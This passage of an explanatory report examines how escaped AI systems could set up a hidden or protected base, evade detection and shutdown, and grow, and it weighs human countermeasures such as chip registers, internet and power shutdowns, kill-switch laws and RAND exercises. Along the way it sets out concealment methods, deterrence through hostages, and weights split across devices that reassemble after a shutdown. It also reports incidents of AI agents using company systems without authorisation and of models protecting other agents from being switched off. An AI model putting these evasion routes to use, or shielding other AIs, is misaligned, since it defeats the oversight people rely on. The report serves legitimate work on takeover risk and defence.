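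## A site that humans cannot find or will not attack

A few hundred copies of an AI system could survive for years on hacked and rented machines but still be unable to defeat anyone. They could trade, write and steal, but they could not build anything, and few of the machines would be powerful enough to run the best models. In Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes, the AIs therefore look for property where they can run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and military equipment. His fifth premise is that at least one such site is safe from attack.

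Such a *protected base* could be safe because potential attackers don't know where it is or what it is for. It could also be safe because attackers are deterred, expecting to lose more than they would gain, or because people who know where the machines are and could switch them off depend too much on their work. Discovery would end the protection of a hidden base, but not necessarily the other two kinds.

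### The footprint of 10,000 chips

Karnofsky thinks AIs could keep "a huge population in a relatively small space", perhaps underground. The space they need depends on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts it at about 150 MW. At the midpoint of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead, a base with 10,000 H100s would need 14 MW, about as much as 11,000 American homes.

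At the rates worked out earlier for a trillion-parameter model, those chips could run about 190,000 agents on tasks of medium length, or about 16,000 on tasks with very long records, either of which is comparable to the workforce of a large company. Running 300 million copies would take about 16 million chips and 22,000 MW, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, and an operation of that size would be impossible to hide.

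However, the number of copies that fit in a small space will grow. The work chips can do per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year, so after five years at that rate, the same 14 MW could run ten times as many copies.

### What would give the base away

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that data centres with 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable if nobody deliberately conceals them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The base in this example is therefore close to the limit of what inspectors can find.

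Electricity companies would notice a customer who used 14 MW day and night. But the world has between about 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power steadily. In the United States alone, 137 cryptocurrency mines have a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Investigators could use power records to list places to visit, but the base would be one of many.

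The base could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but this leaves other traces. Diesel generators producing 14 MW would burn roughly 84,000 litres a day, so two or three road tankers would have to deliver fuel every day.

Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers could make it stand out, since only 3 percent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

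Public searches have found far fewer data centres than satellite images might reveal. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites holding about 15 percent of the world's AI chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that there are many under 100 MW. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, since they have sharper images and can recruit informers.

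An undersea base would hide its heat, but Teague and colleagues consider it a less likely choice than an underground site or a disguised building. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and most of them can be tracked. Workers would also have to raise the whole capsule to reach a broken part.

Chips are the hardest thing for a base to obtain unnoticed, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest probably belongs to known companies too, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred bases of this size.

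Chip smuggling to China shows how well such purchases can escape notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One alleged case involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, the same size as the imagined base. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that he believes computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

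But the smugglers left a lot of evidence. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of the smuggled computing power. If a base bought its chips in ten batches, each with an independent 25 percent chance of detection, all ten would escape notice only about 6 percent of the time. Customs figures can also expose a trade without identifying any single shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Selling these chips is legal inside China, which gives the smugglers' customers a protection that a hostile AI could not count on.

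The volume of network traffic would be a weak clue to the site. If 190,000 copies each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, their combined output would be about 300 megabits a second, less than some household connections can carry. Investigators would learn more from the traffic's destination, such as a server they already suspect.

AI systems could also split a base across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to see from above than one site with 10,000, but each would need a lease, a power supply and somebody to replace broken parts. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, argues that a secret network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of small sites, and that some of the technicians would report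 it. The argument is about training, which requires machines to exchange large amounts of data. Copies that are only running can work separately, so a base that does no training would need far fewer sites and much less bandwidth between them.

All this assumes that the base's existence has to be hidden. If a human owner buys the chips legally and calls the building a data centre, only its purpose has to be hidden. MIRI and others propose inspections and a rule that anyone with more than 16 H100s must register them, but no country requires this yet. Without such a rule, hiding the purpose of a site with 10,000 chips seems quite possible, though one dissatisfied employee could expose it.

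### A base inside a company

The AIs might not need a building of their own. In one of Karnofsky's variants, they falsify what a company sees and use its server farm as their headquarters.

If the AI systems hid their base inside a company's data centers, the company would buy the chips, pay for the power and send technicians when something broke. The base could also use a tiny share of the company's computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 10,000 would have been 0.6 percent of them. A company would be more likely to overlook a loss of that size than the takeover of its entire server farm. If a takeover meant that a telephone company's agents stopped answering customers, for example, the customers would complain.

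To defend against this kind of deception, the company has to measure the machines with instruments that the AIs cannot reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw may reveal whether chips are training a model or running one. That would expose a secret training run on servers meant to be answering customers, but not copies doing secret work instead of their assigned work, because the chips do the same kind of calculation for both. To find those copies, the company would have to compare the computing it pays for with what its customers receive.

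In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept a message board on the company's systems, and staff had investigated an earlier board without stopping the test. This shows that AI agents can use a company's computers for something unauthorised in view of the people responsible. But those agents did little to hide the board, and the episode lasted only days. An AI headquarters on a company's servers would have to go unnoticed through years of audits, repairs and upgrades. It would also have no protection once discovered, because the company knows where its servers are.

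### A base that people hesitate to attack

Karnofsky expects an AI base to gain weapons and human allies until people become reluctant to attack it, as they are with many relatively small countries. North Korea, for example, is poor and isolated, but it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites.

Iran is a less encouraging example for the AIs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, which took place before Iran had a nuclear weapon. Iran's population of some ninety million, its army and its large stock of missiles did not prevent the strikes. A protected AI base would have to pass through the same stage, when it is dangerous enough to alarm people but not to deter them from attacking.

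Small countries also have civilians, whom most attackers would rather not kill, and borders that other governments recognise. A building full of servers has neither protection, but AIs running there could try to deter an attack by holding people on the site hostage, or by threatening something people need, such as a power grid that their copies have broken into.

Deterrence also works only if people are unsure what the base is for, because a threat to kill a million people won't deter anyone who is convinced that waiting means everyone dies. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability *s*, retaliation for it would kill *C* people, and the base, if left alone, has a probability *p* of killing *L* people. Attacking saves lives on average when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is all 8 billion people, *s* is one half and *C* is a million, that is true whenever *p* is above 1 in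 4,000.

Karnofsky anticipates this. He thinks it would be clear that the AIs were seeking autonomy and taking some unethical actions, but that "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous". That is plausible, because governments seldom start a war over a danger that most of their advisers put at 1 in 4,000, even if the arithmetic would justify it. They would probably ask for more evidence, and *C* would rise while they waited, because the AIs would be arming their base.

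Attackers may also be able to deny responsibility. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipelines to show how hard it is to establish who attacked something under the sea. Sabotage of a power line or a shipment of chips can be just as hard to trace, and the AI systems running a base cannot credibly threaten to retaliate against an attacker they cannot identify.

An existing government would protect the AIs better than their own weapons would. A nuclear-armed state could shelter a base because it believed the AIs were working for it. Other states might be wary of attacking, although Barnett and colleagues describe a proposal for rival states to deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Fewer people could then switch the AIs off, but the government sheltering them still could, because it would control their power supply. They would be safe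 from it only while it misunderstood their aims or depended on them.

### Systems that people cannot afford to switch off

Human dependence on AI systems protects them even if they have no hiding place or weapons. Christiano's correlated automation failure, mentioned at the start, is one possible outcome of this dependence. In an economy run largely by automated systems, a shock such as a war or a natural disaster makes a few systems malfunction. Their failures change the conditions in which other systems work, and those systems fail too because nothing in their training resembled the new conditions. People become frightened and make further mistakes.

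Once people could no longer recover from such a breakdown, the systems that had been seeking influence would gain more by seizing control of what remained than by continuing to cooperate with people. They would not need to plan this together, because each would be responding to the same change in its situation. Christiano's scenario therefore requires less than Karnofsky's, which assumes that AIs coordinate, and it needs no headquarters. But it does require people to have handed over so much to AI that they cannot run essential services themselves, and he thinks avoiding that dependence could be very expensive.

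The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the damage from losing one widely used product. The security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1 percent of those in use. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

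An AI shutdown could cost much more. If AI did a tenth of the work in a $30 trillion economy, stopping it would cost about $8 billion a day, even if the shutdown did no other damage. An official weighing that loss against a one percent chance of disaster would be under great pressure to wait.

But the outage is also evidence that people can cope. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, but staff went back to paper and most of the trouble was over within two weeks. They coped because they still knew how to work without the computers, and because the failure was an accident and the suppliers were trying to help.

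People's dependence on AIs protects those AIs less once they have openly turned against people, because people lose little by switching off systems that no longer do their jobs. Until then, the AIs gain time by being useful. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs outside the base openly side with those inside only once the base is ready.

In 2026, companies could still reduce their reliance on autonomous AI agents. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use such agents. In July, 75 percent of these companies either already let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey, but it suggests that many companies did not yet regard unsupervised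 agents as indispensable.

### Whether people would act on warning signs

Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the danger in time, even with some warning signs. Many people expect AI systems to reveal themselves long before they are strong enough to win, through early attempts at theft or escape that fail, frighten the public and lead governments to step in. Karnofsky agrees that there would be some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people still go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of succeeding together.

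The analogy works because a government may know for years that it is unpopular without knowing which protest will bring out a million people. But revolutions are a biased sample. Governments survive most periods of unrest, yet historians write much more about those that fell than about those that saw trouble coming and made concessions, arrested the organisers or bought off the army.

People can read much of what an AI writes, rerun it in tests that offer a fake chance to rebel, and retrain it. No government can do all of this with its citizens. But AIs do not have to feed their families or fear for their lives, so they may be able to wait much longer than human rebels.

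The incidents of summer 2026 were warning signs of the kind this objection refers to, and the public noticed them. In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a poll published the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

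Even so, the CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models also called for a slowdown, but President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. By early December, Congress had not passed the kill-switch bill, and the companies were still releasing stronger models.

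So far, people have reacted much as Karnofsky predicted when he wrote that scattered incidents would not make the world stop using AI. But nobody had shown that any of these agents wanted to overthrow humanity, so it would have been strange to respond as if they did. An AI caught building a secret base would be a fairer test of the objection. That would probably provoke a far stronger reaction, provided that people caught it early and agreed about what they had found.

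### How fast a base could grow

The sixth premise is that AIs at the base gain money, machines and allies faster than humans can gather the means to stop them. Suppose the 10,000 chips earn the usual rental price of about $3 an hour each, or $263 million a year. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $10 million, so after a year the base could buy roughly another 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

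The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a base that only doubled each year would lose about 40 percent of its share annually. It might do somewhat better because newer chips offer more computing power for the money, but everyone else can buy those chips too.

The base would grow much faster if its copies earned more than the going rate. If each of the 190,000 copies earned a dollar an hour, the base would make $1.7 billion a year, enough to expand nearly eightfold. After two years at that pace it would have almost 600,000 chips, nearly as many as have been smuggled to China in total. It would also draw hundreds of megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that sites with hundreds of thousands of chips use as much power as a small city, and that anyone can see their transmission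 lines in public satellite images.

A base would be hard to hide once it grew large, so before then it would need weapons, a government's protection or some other way to survive being found.

The base would also have to find chip sellers. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, reports that chipmakers could not meet demand in 2026 and that some customers were offering twice the usual price for supplies. The base could not make its own chips either. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible at present. Barnett and colleagues think governments already have the technology to shut down chip factories and verify that they have stopped. A shutdown would halt the base's growth, but it would also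 prevent everyone else from expanding their computing power.

A large new site takes a long time to build, even when the builders don't need to hide it. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years, a few thousand construction workers and $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Repairs would limit research more than they would limit ordinary work. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would stop nearly five times a day, and technicians would have to reseat cables and replace parts by hand. If the base used all its chips for training, it would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations, which Anthropic used as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, and it could not run any copies during that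 time.

The base could more plausibly grow through research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such work needs relatively few chips and appears more difficult to detect than past weapons programmes. If the AIs found a way to run twice as many copies of themselves on the same hardware, they could double their numbers without buying anything or using more power. But at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had 170 times as many chips in total as the base, and it could use some of them to run its own AIs on the same problems. A small base would get ahead only if its researchers were much better, or if AIs elsewhere secretly shared their findings with it.

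The comparison with the human economy would also matter less if a large share of the world's AIs changed sides. People would then be trying to contain the base with computers they could not trust, and the number of chips at the base would hardly matter. Karnofsky's first case depends on AIs changing sides in this way. In his second case, the base starts as a very small business and can grow only by trading with the much larger world around it.

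The base might not have to outgrow anybody if its AIs could develop a weapon capable of killing most people. Karnofsky includes bioweapons among the things a headquarters might work on. Such an attack would also kill the workers who keep power stations and chip factories running, which gives the AIs a reason to wait until robots can replace them. The strength of that reason is uncertain, because a base with its own power source could perhaps run for years on the chips it already had. Microsoft once left 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, with nobody to repair them, and fewer than 1 percent failed.

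## Emergency measures against widely spread systems

Suppose the telephone company's agent has had a year to spread before anyone understands what it is doing. Some copies run on servers rented under false names, others run on hacked office machines and television boxes, and a man abroad owns a warehouse of chips that the agent uses. No single company can stop the agent any more, but most copies still depend on banks, networks and power stations that people control.

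Defenders don't have to stop every copy at once. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the population eventually dies out if people remove copies faster than new ones appear. A measure can therefore help just by making new copies harder to start. The main difficulty is that the measures that reach the most copies also do the most harm to everyone else.

### What each measure reaches

| What people cut off | Copies it stops | Copies it misses | Cost to everyone else |
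|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Copies that pay for servers or for the use of a model | Copies on hacked machines, or in a building that a helper has paid for | Frozen accounts for some honest customers |
| Accounts | Agents that call a company's model | Copies that run an open-weight model themselves | More identity checks, and some wrongly closed accounts |
| Hosting | Copies on rented servers | Copies on private or household machines | Small for one server, large for a whole cloud region |
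| AI chips | Large models in known data centres | Small models on ordinary devices, and chips that nobody has registered | Loss of most AI services |
| Networks | Agents that need a distant model, and worms looking for new machines | Copies with their own weights, which keep running where they are | Disruption to payments, deliveries, hospitals and emergency services |
| Electricity | Nearly everything on the grid | Sites with generators, and weights saved on disks | Deaths within hours, then shortages of water and food |

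Companies can freeze money, close accounts and shut down rented servers without disturbing most people. To prepare for this, Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms. They also suggest looking for security holes before a rogue system finds them, and running publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with such a system.

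Identity checks create a lot of review work when copies are rare. Suppose a hosting company has a million customers, of whom 100 are copies of the agent. If a check catches 95 percent of the copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers, it will flag 95 copies and about 10,000 honest customers. The company's staff could review them all once, in an emergency, but probably not every week. The other five copies would pass, as would any copy whose human helper showed a real passport.

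Controlling chips is a better way to stop the most capable copies, which need a lot of them. Barnett and colleagues consider two measures ready to use: tracking new chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, and sending inspectors to count the chips there. They give chips that reliably report their own location the lowest rating for readiness. They want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. With a good register of chips, officials could visit every large data centre and ask what each group of chips was doing. If they ran out of time, they could switch off all the AI chips. That would stop most AI services, but much of the ordinary internet could continue because it runs on other machines.

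A register would not help with copies on household devices. Defenders would have to find those copies before switching them off, perhaps by tracing the internet address a copy uses or by recognising text that a particular model wrote. An address may lead only to another hacked machine that passes messages along. Barnett and colleagues accept that if many copies ran on consumer hardware or a botnet, finding them might be "effectively impossible". Defenders would then have to choose between leaving the copies running and using measures that affect everybody's devices.

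### Shutting down the internet

The most detailed study of such drastic measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Vermeer assumes that a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He does not cover more limited steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks these would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and much of his paper explains why they may not be viable.

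One option is a global internet shutdown, which Vermeer thinks could work in three ways.

The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest companies that carry traffic between these networks withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need control of almost all these companies simultaneously, and most of them are probably foreign. Automatic monitoring might also detect and reverse the change.

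Alternatively, the United States could attack the domain name system, which translates names, such as a newspaper's web address, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be easier to arrange. Many other computers keep their own records of names, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. However, an AI system can store the numbers itself, so the attack might hardly affect it, while people would lose the web.

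The third method is to disconnect cables. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks together, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Nobody could disconnect them all in time, but Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would keep working. The remaining links would be slower, so an AI system would take longer to copy itself to new machines. A 500-gigabyte set of weights that takes about an hour to send at one gigabit per second would take more than a month at one megabit per second.

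Governments can cut off most internet access within their own borders. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country was offline for five days. A global shutdown would cost far more. If it stopped a third of the world's economic output, the loss would be about $100 billion a day. Vermeer also expects serious harm to public safety and essential services.

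Shutting down the internet would temporarily slow these systems. Agents that depend on a model running elsewhere would stop working, and worms would have trouble reaching new machines, but a copy with the model's weights on its own machine would keep running. People would have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate the search. Facebook had a smaller version of this problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its network for about six hours. Its engineers lost their usual remote access and had trouble reaching the equipment to repair it.

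### Cutting the power

A blackout shuts down the household devices that a register of chips would miss, but it leaves saved weights undamaged and works badly against data centres. Most data centres have backup generators with at least a day's fuel, and a protected base might produce all its own electricity. So the television boxes would go off first, along with traffic lights and home medical equipment, while the copies on the best hardware kept running.

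Vermeer also considers destroying electronics by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse can create a field of 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. This can put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, perhaps destroying the component attached to it, and more across longer cables. A slower part can wreck the equipment that carries electricity across a country.

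Each explosion would produce a strong field over only a small area. The strongest fields require an explosion less than about 100 kilometres up. It would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

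It is also unclear what the pulse would destroy, and only setting off a real one could settle the question. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres are often built in a similar way, and a base could add more shielding. The pulse might therefore do more damage to the power grid, and to the computers people needed for their defence, than to the machines it was meant to destroy.

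Other nuclear powers would see missiles launched towards them and might fire back before anyone could explain that the target was software. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using an electromagnetic pulse are extremely unlikely to all be met at once, especially on a global scale. A pulse would be unnecessary against a few known data centres, because people could cut the power to them.

### Sending AI after AI

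Vermeer finds specialised AI somewhat more promising but calls it highly speculative. He describes two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine, as the hostile system does.

*Digital vermin* would compete with the hostile system for computing power by occupying the same machines and keeping the chips busy with useless calculations. To keep up, they would have to modify themselves to suit each new environment. Ideally they would contain a switch to turn them off afterwards, but the hostile system might find the switch and use it. Without a switch, the vermin could remain on computers worldwide after the hostile system was defeated.

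A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the hostile system and delete them. It would have to break into machines, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter obedient could also make it lose. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while its opponent relied on hacked machines. Judging by the earlier comparison of television boxes with a single rack of modern chips, this advantage in computing power could be enormous.

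All this fails if Karnofsky's second premise is true and the hunters side with the hostile system. People would then have given that system data centres, hacking skills and permission to enter everyone's machines, and would have been safer without the hunters.

Evidence so far suggests that an AI system used to hunt down and turn off other AIs might side with them instead. In the Berkeley experiment, models from six developers protected other AI agents from being turned off. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Neither case shows that a model trained to hunt would refuse to do so. But even a willing hunter could be useless if it reported an infected machine as clean because it found the copy's explanation convincing.

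Using AI hunters from several developers would help only if the hunters didn't all have the same fault. People could also plant harmless decoys and count how many the hunters report, though a disloyal hunter could pass this test by recognising the decoys. It is safer to give AI defensive work that people can check. Engineers can test whether a repair closes a security hole without trusting the model that wrote it, but they can't easily check a report that ten million household devices are clean.

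Defensive AI is therefore most useful in Karnofsky's second case, where one system has escaped and the world's other AIs have no reason to join it. In his first case, hostile AIs already do much of the world's work, so any AI that people chose for defense would probably be one of them.

### Why containment has to end in removal

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, tries to organize such measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. His framework first separates cases where people couldn't regain control from those where they could, but at extreme cost. In the first, only earlier precautions would have helped. In the second, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial, meaning an AI system intentionally works against human control, or accidental, meaning no system plans it. An accidental loss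 might occur if trading agents reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene, or if a country came to depend so heavily on AI that it could no longer decide to switch it off.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading goes outside its safe range. An adversary would adapt to an automatic rule and wait for the reset, so officials facing one should tighten restrictions step by step and keep each restriction until they have confirmed it is safe to lift. He divides the measures into three classes by the severity of the incident.

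| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility affected | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, human approval at set points |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Dividing or closing networks, denying access to compute | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national limits on compute |
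| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries |

On this account, a measure is justified when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measure would cause. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to permanently lose control. He generally advises against automatic triggers for such a shutdown because a single false alarm would be catastrophic.

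The class of measures people need depends on timing. Just after a capable system escapes, it still depends on a few identifiable machines, and shutting those down might be enough. Gruetzemacher describes a short window before the system has spread or set up backups. Karnofsky's second case begins in that window, and the measures become much more burdensome once it closes. Gruetzemacher treats a swarm of less capable copies on cloud servers and household devices as a separate case. Such a swarm is hard to eradicate because it is so widespread and keeps replicating.

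Containing a system stops it from acting freely but may leave it intact. If people then reconnect the networks, they face the same threat again, and the system has learned how they respond. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that has divided its weights among many consumer devices before the shutdown. A small program left running elsewhere monitors the news and, when restrictions begin to lift, reassembles the weights and restarts the system.

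A rough calculation suggests that defenders would need to clean almost every device. Suppose the weights are in 15 pieces, each piece is on 100 devices, and the system is lost once every copy of any one piece is gone. If defenders clean 95 percent of the devices at random, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one copy of every piece remains. If they clean 99 percent, the chance drops to about one in a thousand. Nearly all the effect comes from cleaning the last few percent of devices, whose owners are likely to be hard to reach.

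Gruetzemacher writes that one sure method is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring electricity but not networks. Replacing all computers and network equipment would be nearly as certain. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence. A contained system would probably keep quiet, and after a month without an incident, the pressure to reconnect would be very strong. He would use Vermeer's hunters at this stage because, although they act too slowly to contain an outbreak, they might be able to remove what is left.

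Gruetzemacher puts much of his hope in preparation. If a country has stored food and medicine and can run its hospitals without the internet, its leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time. Credible preparations might even deter an AI system that was weighing its chances of success. He also wants power stations to keep a physical off switch that nobody can override remotely, and robots to stop working unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also protect people from criminals and hostile states that used AI. Most of these preparations would be useful even if Karnofsky's scenario never happened.

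The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm what it is. This is a serious gap because officials must know whether they face an adversary or an accident before they can choose between the framework's columns.

### A rehearsal at RAND

RAND has tested what officials might do when they don't know what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, some of them very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. (Donors to the RAND centre that ran the exercise include Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded.) In each two-hour session, the participants played the president's top security advisers.

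They first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. They had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. A week later in the story, they heard that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled and whose motives were unknown. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

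The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

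The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. A wrong guess about who was responsible for an attack could therefore waste time and turn the most important partner into an enemy. A hostile AI would benefit greatly from this confusion, even if it hadn't caused it. A milder case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discovered only after the Hugging Face attack that its own models were responsible.

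Some steps made sense whoever was to blame. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every session they also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, many of which would have come from foreign manufacturers, but they did not know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it.

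After hearing that the attackers were AI agents, participants in all four sessions wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks the group would need to organise any of this. Others disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might also smash equipment needed for the recovery.

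The exercise is weak evidence that AI could do such things, because its designers assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere. It is better evidence of how people respond, since experienced officials, given no warning and two hours to talk, spent much of their time on questions that somebody could have answered beforehand. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency, set up in advance.

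### Powers and plans in 2026

Neither Lieu's kill-switch bill, which Congress has not passed, nor the European Union's AI Act would do much about copies that a developer doesn't control. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is unclear whether an escaped AI system would count as either.

Britain has debated the question most directly. In February 2026, a minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that the technology department's register of AI risks includes loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In May, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow ministers to receive "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of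 data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it with Sobel. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* describes a similar proposal in the House of Lords by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones.

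The UK government rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, found the decision understandable. He thought one country could not make a switch work without the help of AI providers and everyone who runs the infrastructure.

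The government is right that a British switch could not stop a system with copies in twenty countries, but neither could any other country's switch on its own. If every government decides against having a switch for this reason, none will have one when they need to act together. Ministers could also use a British switch to remove the copies on British servers, which matters if those copies are attacking British hospitals. The stronger objection to the amendment is that ministers might use the power by mistake or for some other purpose, and a mistaken shutdown of large data centres would be very expensive.

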